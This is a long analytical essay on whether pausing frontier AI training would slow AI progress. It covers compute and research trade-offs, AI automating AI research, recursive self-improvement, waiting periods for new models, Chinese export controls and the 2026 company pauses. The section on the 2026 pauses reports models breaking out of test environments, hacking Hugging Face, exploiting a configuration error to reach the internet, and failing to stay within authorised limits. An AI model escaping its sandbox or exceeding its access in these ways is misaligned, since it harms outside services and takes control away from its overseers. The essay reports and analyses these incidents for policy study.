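A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least, though they considered all five inputs important. However, cheaper computing helped developers both train larger models and run more experiments, and the answers don't separate these two effects. Unusually many respondents also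 answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine 30 digital copies of each employee thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most researchers said the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. They estimated that AI would progress between 2 and 20 times as fast.

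The production function can turn these guesses into an elasticity. With equal weights, a 900-fold increase in labour doubles output at an elasticity of 0.5 and raises it 20-fold at about 0.93. At those elasticities, a tenfold cut in compute would leave 18% to 30% of normal output. This conversion is rough, because nobody has seen research with 900 times the labour. The true elasticity for algorithmic work could also be higher, because some of the progress in question would come from larger training runs, which extra researchers wouldn't speed up. The five researchers came from the interviewers' own professional networks and probably expected faster progress than most of their colleagues.

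Their comments on particular kinds of work are perhaps more useful than the numbers. One researcher said that experiments were already waiting for compute. But small experiments usually take longer to code than to run, and another researcher thought that fine-tuning depended more on talent than on compute. One expected researchers to use up the easy advances and then get diminishing returns unless compute grew too. If so, a shortage of compute might slow research only a little in its first year and much more later.

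Ho and Whitfill propose testing this more directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. They concede that only a few organisations could afford to check whether the resulting methods work at frontier scale.

### Freed chips

If OpenAI had cancelled its final runs in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more compute for experiments, because those runs used so little of its research and development compute. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute that year and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, whose cost it spread over several years. The 11% figure depends on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI spread this cost over two years, which would make the actual research spending $2 billion.

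According to the table, 11% more compute would raise research output by about 5%, or not at all if the elasticity is zero. Losing the final runs alone is therefore no reason to expect experiments to slow down.

A broader pause would free more chips but also do more damage to research. Suppose that final runs take 10% of a company's research and development compute, large rehearsals and unreleased models take 40%, and smaller experiments take the rest. A rule that stopped both final runs and rehearsals would let the company double the compute for smaller experiments. With equal weights, those experiments would yield 33% more at an elasticity of 0.5 and 46% more at an elasticity of 2. But researchers would lose the rehearsals, from which they learn the most about how a method behaves in a large model.

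These budgets have grown a lot since 2024. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and roughly half of that, around 870,000 H100s, went to research and development. Epoch AI says that a company with a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. A pause that stopped only larger runs would therefore still allow the many GPT-4-sized runs that Steven Byrnes thought better algorithms might need.

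A company might not give the chips freed by a pause to its researchers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool", to be divided between research, building new models and serving customers. Customers could use some of the freed chips, since Anthropic says in the filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Anthropic also warns that it may be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change.

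A cap on total compute frees no chips. Suppose a cap took away a quarter of the chips OpenAI used in 2025, and the company kept serving its customers as before. Research and development had half of the chips, so it would lose half of its compute. With equal weights, research output would fall to between 50% and 73% of normal.

A cap that only stopped companies from adding chips would also slow research, because their compute has been growing rapidly. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of their model that includes both labour and experiment compute, with an elasticity of substitution of one. In the long run, efficiency's growth rate is proportional to a weighted average of their growth rates. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute froze, staff kept growing at that rate and compute had a weight of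 two-thirds, efficiency would eventually grow only about 1.3-fold a year instead of threefold. Whitfill and colleagues think hiring would plausibly slow along with compute, which would reduce growth further.

Another model also suggests that stopping compute growth can slow research more than moving chips away from it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a company's compute doubles every six months, and the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The speed of research is assumed to rise with the square root of the compute it uses. If the company cuts research's share of its compute from 50% to 25%, the transition takes only 22 months, because the growing stock of chips soon makes up for the smaller share. If its total compute instead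 stays at the starting level and research keeps its 50% share, the same equation gives nearly 32 months. Because the square-root relationship is not based on measurement, the comparison is more useful than the exact durations.

### Money, people and rivals

A pause could also slow research indirectly, by making it harder to pay for. Cancelling a large run would save money at first, because research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The bigger worry is that investors might leave. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and would presumably struggle to raise that much if investors thought it would never train a better model. They would have less reason to leave if the pause had a known end date. Respondents to the 2024 survey thought that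 halving funding over the past decade would have slowed AI noticeably, but less than halving the fall in computing costs would have.

Companies would also still have a strong reason to do research during a pause. In Gan's model of three competing companies, much of the hurry comes from the commercial reward for arriving first. A general pause on large runs would delay that reward but not remove it, because the company with the best methods when the pause ends could train the best model.

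During a pause, AI companies may find it harder to keep researchers than funding. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of staff growth implies that more than half of OpenAI's employees at any time have joined within the past year, so a fall in recruitment would soon leave the company with far fewer researchers than it had planned. Pay seems to help attract researchers. Epoch AI notes that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and guesses that this is part of why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A pause in the United States alone might make American institutions less attractive if it lowered pay or made the work less interesting. Nobody has measured how many researchers would leave or decide not to join.

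Some researchers might move to safety work, as Anthropic's did during its own pause. If a company moved 10% of its capabilities researchers and gave the rest 11% more compute, the two changes would almost exactly cancel out, assuming an elasticity of substitution of one and equal weights on labour and compute. Moving more researchers would slow capabilities research. However, some safety work also makes models more capable, so some of the transferred labour would still contribute to capabilities.

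Finally, companies would have fewer new models to learn from. After OpenAI released o1, several competitors built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI thinks such imitation can be especially fast because one company's success shows that an approach works, which leads others to put more effort into it. If everyone stopped releasing more powerful models, each company would have to find out more by itself.

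This would affect companies behind the frontier most. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A shortage of compute can push companies like these to try risky ideas that would save a lot of it, and DeepSeek has found some important ones. But Epoch AI concludes that these companies probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage, even though they can copy published methods and train on the outputs of better models. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that training on such outputs can reduce the compute they need several-fold.

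Chinese companies have stayed fairly close behind the frontier with much less compute, partly because others paid for the experiments that showed what worked. Under a strict global cap, nobody would be running those experiments, so a tenfold cut in everyone's compute would slow research more than one would expect from the Chinese companies' record.

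## Could existing AI systems carry on the research?

A company that couldn't hire researchers during a pause could still run more copies of the AI systems it already had. This would hardly have helped in 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that models then could not coherently work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. He thinks a pause made little sense at that time because safety researchers had so little to study, but that slowing down makes sense now because they could learn a great deal from today's models. But a model capable enough to be worth studying may also be capable enough to help build its successor, and a training pause would not stop developers from using it for that.

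CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than finding one, but researchers have to do a lot of it before they can improve on each other's work.

Companies would also enter a pause with unreleased models. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026 and was using unreleased models in its research.

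### How much of the work AI can lead

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development its model Claude "leads". The share was 26% in August, up from almost nothing in February. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* explains that Claude leads a task if it can complete complex work from start to finish on a simple instruction, with a person supervising. A version of Claude rated the work on a scale that an outside AI company had developed, and people then checked the ratings. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering, but it found no case of Claude working fully autonomously.

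If Claude leads mostly routine tasks, the 26% of tasks it leads may account for far less than 26% of the advances. Another weakness is that one version of Claude graded the work of others, although the human check helps. Human researchers would still be there during a pause, so its effect would depend on how much they and the existing models can do together, much more than on whether Claude could manage alone.

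OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), also in September, that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to progress from an automated intern to an automated researcher by March 2028.

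Agents did less well in an outside test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. Still, the agents failed at the research beyond engineering, which people would have to supply during a pause.

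Agents have done better when they could measure whether an idea worked. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models had to propose and test hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. Much of the search for better training methods is more like this project than like writing a NeurIPS paper, because a researcher can train a small model and see whether the loss falls.

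### How much faster research has become

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, but that doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times as fast, the researcher would finish the same work only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Anthropic ran into this problem when people could no longer review code as quickly as Claude wrote it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

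Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, nevertheless calculated with several economic models, and in every one the extra code implied that a researcher's total output had more than doubled. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when AI writes most of the code. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regarded this as very weak evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had cited METR's earlier research on how badly people judge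 such things.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and published the best available estimate in November 2026. Based on benchmark scores, it found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR put the speed-up at about two but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. People were still doing the research, with AI as an assistant, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

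The estimate has several weaknesses. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The result also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing in part that the details could help other developers go faster.

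Anthropic had earlier found, using data that are now old, no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. METR's central estimate doesn't quite contradict this, because if AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But METR's range of uncertainty easily includes a twofold acceleration, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration.

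METR was also confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, so the extra progress presumably came mostly from better methods. This would make a training pause less effective. In the earlier example, training compute normally grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, and 41% of progress continues during a two-year freeze. For overall progress to run 1.9 times as fast with the same growth in compute, methods have to improve 3.2 times as fast. If they kept improving at that rate during the freeze, 69% of progress would continue, and the delay would fall from 1.2 years to about 0.6. With an overall speed-up of 1.3, 54% of progress would continue, and with a speed-up of 3, 80% would.

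Methods might not keep improving that fast without larger training runs. METR saw no evidence that experiment compute or anything else would be a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view had changed several times during the investigation. It was also studying a company that could expect to keep adding chips and training new models.

### Self-improvement on fixed hardware

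The most serious worry about a pause that leaves research alone is that AI could go on improving itself without any new chips. Suppose a company can run 10,000 AI researchers, and they find a way to run each one with half the compute. The same chips can then run 20,000. The next halving will probably be harder to find. If each halving takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers will find it in 75% of the time, so a gap of 12 months between halvings would shrink to 9 months and then to less than 7. If each one takes three times as much work, the gap would instead grow to 18 months and then 27.

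In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Tom Davidson argued that software might improve ten times as fast once AI could fully automate AI research. By software he meant every source of AI progress except compute, and he guessed that it had driven about half of that progress over five years. He listed several things that could prevent the speedup, including diminishing returns, the time needed to retrain models and the cost of experiments, but he considered none of them decisive. Davidson now works on this possibility with colleagues at Forethought.

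Many critics think the computing power needed for experiments is the deciding factor. Adding AI researchers doesn't add chips, and because these researchers run on chips themselves, fewer are left for experiments. Existing data can't settle whether careful thought is a good substitute for experiments. If it isn't, most of the second 10,000 researchers will spend their time waiting for results. Davidson's argument also starts from AI that can do all of the research, which METR didn't find at Anthropic.

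*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, sets out how strong the feedback has to be. With the number of human researchers and the amount of compute held constant, progress keeps speeding up if:

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better methods on AI > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The other two terms measure how much more research gets done when AI improves, and how much AI improves when methods do. If the product of the three terms is below one, progress continues but gradually slows, because good ideas get harder to find and better AI doesn't fully make up for it.

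Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the product exceeds one if AI research becomes at least 15% more productive with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the benchmark scale described earlier. They calculated from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual figure had been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, a 9% gain makes research 2.4 times as productive, while a 15% gain would make it four times as productive.

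They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet speeding itself up in a self-sustaining way, though they add that the 9% has been rising. The conclusion is also fragile because the 15% threshold falls as the return to research rises. The estimates of efficiency growth that they list range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining at small scale to tenfold for all methods together. Even compared with a threefold rate, the tenfold estimate implies a return about twice as high, which is proportionally a bigger gap than that between 9% and 15%.

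A training pause would weaken the feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better ones, in a way that a cap on the size of each run would not. Better methods produce better AI researchers only when someone trains a model with those methods. Under a cap, developers could keep training new models at the permitted size and use each one to help find methods for the next. If they couldn't train any new frontier models, they could improve the old ones only through post-training, better tools and cheaper inference. Research would still go faster than it did in 2023, but it would be less likely to keep accelerating.

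The equation used earlier for a complete freeze of experiment compute gives a rough estimate of how much existing AI could help. In that example, efficiency improved 2.7 to 3.7 times over two years, instead of ninefold. If existing AI doubled the research input from the first day and then never got better, efficiency would improve 3.9 to 5.1 times, which is substantially more but not enough to make up for the missing compute.

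Existing models might also run out of problems that suit them. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, for example in making a trained model run faster, and least in designing new architectures, where checking takes many. Some of the easily checked problems have a limit. If the low-level programs that run on a chip already use 50% of its capacity, nobody can make them more than twice as fast. Progress could then speed up for a while and stop once the remaining resources go to parts that AI can't improve.

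Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI expects AI to contribute to the fundamental work as well. The Free Press Journal reports his warning that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027". He argues that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so a sufficiently capable model might find many of them in quick succession. He saw something similar in mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year. After it upgraded one of them, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another.

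If Pachocki is right, the effect of a pause depends heavily on when it begins. If OpenAI had paused training just before that upgrade, it would have missed the mathematical results, at least for a while. A pause that begins after someone has trained a model that can find new pretraining methods might not prevent the avalanche at all.

Mathematics may be a misleading comparison, however, because a proof is right or wrong whatever hardware one has, while most new pretraining methods need experiments. During a pause, an AI system might produce many promising ideas while researchers had enough chips to test only some of them, and none at the largest scale. Pachocki doesn't claim that automation is already the main cause of progress. He attributes the steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. METR's picture of Anthropic is quite different, though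 the two companies were measuring different things.

### A waiting period for new models

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a small restriction aimed at this feedback. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to develop future models (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes speed limits on self-improvement among his principles for legislation, but still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

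The wait would slow research most if each model did all the work of building the next. Research would then stop until the wait ended, and each generation would take 14 or 90 days longer.

| Time per generation without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 270 days |
| 42 days | 56 days | 132 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 97 days |

If a generation takes 180 days to develop, a 14-day wait adds little. If it takes seven days, the same wait triples the total time. However fast AI became at research, a company could get through at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. A fixed wait is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a sudden runaway, but it would do little to slow progress at its 2026 pace.

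It is weaker still because people and older models can carry on the research. During a 14-day wait, the company keeps working with its previous model, so each improvement in its AI assistants reaches its researchers two weeks late. If the contribution of AI to research doubled every six months, a two-week delay would reduce that contribution by about 5% at any given time, and a 90-day delay by about 29%. The three models that Anthropic finished between July and October came roughly six weeks apart. If all of them had advanced the frontier, a 14-day wait would have kept the newest one out of capabilities research about a third of the time, and a 90-day wait at that pace would have kept the newest two out all of the time.

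The effect of a pause also depends heavily on what counts as a new model. Developers can improve an existing model by post-training it again, and many small updates could add up to a large advance even if no single one seemed to advance the state of the art. A rule that ignored such updates would not cover the improvements that a training pause permits.

During a training pause, the 14- or 90-day wait before researchers can use a new model would not, on its own, restrict them for long. Every model the company already had would soon be past the wait, and researchers could use all of them to look for better methods. The wait would next apply to the first frontier model trained after the pause, which might already have been built using those methods.

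## What happened when AI developers were held back?

Nobody has stopped frontier training everywhere, but some developers have worked under narrower limits. Since 2022, US export controls have restricted the chips that Chinese companies can buy, which works somewhat like a compute cap. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own training for days or weeks at a time.

### Chinese developers under export controls

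In October 2022 the United States banned exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. It does the calculations for AI training as fast as the banned H100, but it exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed, which is a disadvantage when one model is spread over many chips. A year later the United States banned the H800 as well.

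DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says training took 2.79 million chip-hours in total, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took about 54 days. The model's size and training data imply roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

DeepSeek saved compute in several ways:

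- V3 has 671 billion parameters, divided among many small sub-networks called experts, and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The software sends a token to experts on at most four machines, which limits traffic over the slow links.
- Multi-head latent attention compresses the data that the model stores about earlier tokens. DeepSeek introduced it in V2, which stored 93% less of this data than the company's previous model.
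- Most of the multiplication uses 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.
- A scheduling method called DualPipe lets chips calculate while their data is in transit.

The first and last of these support the view that scarcity redirected effort to algorithms, because they make the most sense on chips with slow connections, and a company with unlimited H100s would have had less reason to develop them. But they mostly recover performance lost to the export controls, so they are weak evidence that a shortage speeds up algorithmic progress in general.

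Latent attention would help any developer, and scarcity may not have prompted it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that latent attention began with one young researcher's personal interest, and that a team then spent months getting it to work. He also said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training, and another factor of two to getting less out of the data. So after nearly two years of export controls, he did not think that scarcity had made Chinese methods better than American ones.

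DeepSeek also had more compute than the $5.6 million suggests. Its technical report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. DeepSeek has not confirmed this estimate. If it is right, V3's training run used about 4% of those 50,000 chips.

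DeepSeek also had enough compute for large tests. Before relying on 8-bit numbers, it trained two smaller models in both formats on about a trillion tokens each, and found that the loss differed by less than 0.25%. Each run of the larger of the two took roughly 10²³ operations, about 50 times the GPT-2 limit that Barnett considered. The export controls therefore didn't stop DeepSeek from running medium-sized experiments that a strict compute cap would have blocked.

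DeepSeek could also learn from the leading developers. It released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI had shown with o1 that the approach worked. DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 model into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, a twentieth of what V3 had taken. The company denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, though it attributed only about 150,000 of them to DeepSeek.

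By DeepSeek's account, better methods have not fully replaced compute. The company wrote in its December 2025 paper on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek planned to fix this by scaling up pretraining.

Chinese models have nevertheless stayed fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Amodei wrote in November that US companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Many Chinese models are also open, so anyone can download and work on them during a pause.

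A steady gap is hard to interpret, because a company that copies the leaders well can stay seven months behind them for years, whether its own research is excellent or mediocre. A better test of how much Chinese developers discover for themselves is what happens when the leaders stop or become harder to copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) had the impression that this was already happening, with OpenAI and Anthropic making distillation harder and Chinese companies starting to fall behind. The reader gave no figures, but if the impression is right, much of the Chinese progress under export controls came from copying American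 companies.

US export controls pushed DeepSeek to get more out of its chips, but it still had plenty of them compared with anyone outside the largest companies, and it could learn from the companies ahead of it. Its record is good evidence that research continues under a loose cap on some developers, but not that it would continue under a cap that binds everyone.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, and most followed security failures. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four unnamed services (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

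| Date in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, disclosed at the end of August | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Other training | Several weeks |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Work on GPT-6 Astra that fell short of new security controls | Work that met the controls | Until the work complied |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release | Some other research | Two weeks |
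| Until 28 August | OpenAI | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | At least ten days |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | Security tests; work on less capable models | 11 days |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Research | No end date |
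| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, citing the model's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, and suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer slowed one of its own models over cyber risks. Anthropic had promised to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026.

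OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its newest models for two weeks while it secured its research environments and attacked them to look for weaknesses. It then resumed some smaller-scale training but held back its largest run. The smaller runs were partly meant to show whether the large one would be safe, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Researchers may also have learned about capabilities from these runs, since testing a new training method on a small scale shows both how well the method works and how the model behaves.

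OpenAI's restrictions limited research more than a training pause would. Immediately after the attack, it also stopped running frontier models on its research clusters for work in which they could execute code. Researchers therefore lost some of the AI assistants they would keep during a training pause. In August, many jobs were still waiting to move to a safer environment, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that safety and alignment research moved first. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

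That is the clearest statement from any of the companies that a pause slowed research. But the delays came from moving and securing whole research environments, which a law against large training runs would not require. OpenAI also did not say how large the delays were.

In the broader September pause, OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of agents moving between systems and reaching the live internet. The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restarted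 reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had already trained the model, so it kept whatever it had learned from doing so. Anthropic had likewise held back its model Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A delayed release hurts a company's market lead more than its research, because its own staff can keep using the model.

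In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January, which is the closest thing to what critics of large training runs have asked for. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Existing Claude models stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

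In a note to the essay, Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research inside Anthropic continued. According to UA.News's summary of the note, this research would make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. He gave no figure, but the earlier example of a two-year freeze allows a rough guess. If 41% of normal progress continues without larger runs, a six-week delay set progress back by about three and a half weeks. If methods improve as fast as METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies, 69% continues and the setback is a little under two weeks.

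The note comes from someone who knows the company's research and had good reason to present the delay as a sacrifice, yet he said that research would make up part of the lost time. He also had a reason to reassure investors, so the note is better evidence that some research continued than of how much it achieved.

Anthropic reassigned staff as well as holding back the training run, which makes the effect of holding back the run harder to isolate. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the first group came mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and that the second included some senior technical leaders. These people would otherwise have used the time to improve methods. If capabilities research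 slowed in December, the transfers could explain the slowdown just as well as the missing training run could.

Anthropic had also begun to assess important new algorithms before using them in training, to check whether they were safe and whether people could still monitor the resulting models. This is a mild restriction on the use of research, since researchers can still look for any method, but a method that fails the assessment does not go into the next model. The company planned to move more of its research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, which could slow its own researchers a little and its imitators more.

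### What the companies released

New models kept arriving during and after the pauses.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, for selected customers at first |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Four Gemini 4 models, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon |
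| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |

The releases in this list are weak evidence that the pauses made no difference, because a release mostly reflects earlier research. OpenAI began to release Astra six days after it restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run, so Astra must have been almost entirely the product of earlier work. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so it already had models available when it put off the next one.

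The effect of Anthropic's delay will take longer to appear. If pretraining starts in January and takes as long as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5, it will finish between April and June 2027. Post-training and safety tests will follow. By then Anthropic will also have made many other changes, and nobody will be able to compare the model with the one it would have started in November.

Google's releases show that a pause at one company does not stop its rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Google's claim that Gemini 4 Neon ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's researchers could still learn from competitors' releases, so even a perfect record of the company's progress in December would overstate how much progress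 would continue under a global pause.

### Why the pauses cannot measure research speed

Even if a pause had stopped all progress at a company, outsiders would have struggled to detect the effect. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. Six weeks without any progress would put a company 0.06 units behind, and 11 days would put it less than 0.02 behind. Differences in release timing would easily hide effects of this size.

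Access to internal data does not solve the problem of measuring a pause's effect. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic works at twice its old speed. If a company working at that rate lost six weeks completely, its average for the year would fall to about 1.8 times the old speed. According to Tech Trenches, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to distinguish 1.8 from 2. Anthropic did pause some training for several weeks during the period METR studied (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), and METR still found a large acceleration overall. That result is compatible with a pause that had no effect or one that stopped a great deal of work for a short time.

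Short pauses also don't show the effects that would matter most in a long one. Researchers can spend six weeks analysing old experiments, tidying up code and trying ideas they had put off, and they may not run out of useful small experiments until much later. This could make research look less dependent on large runs than it would prove to be over two years. But six weeks is also too short for people to reorganise their work around smaller models, or for a team that used to prepare large runs to become good at something else, which could make research look more dependent on large runs than it would prove to be.

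### Can anyone check that a pause happened?

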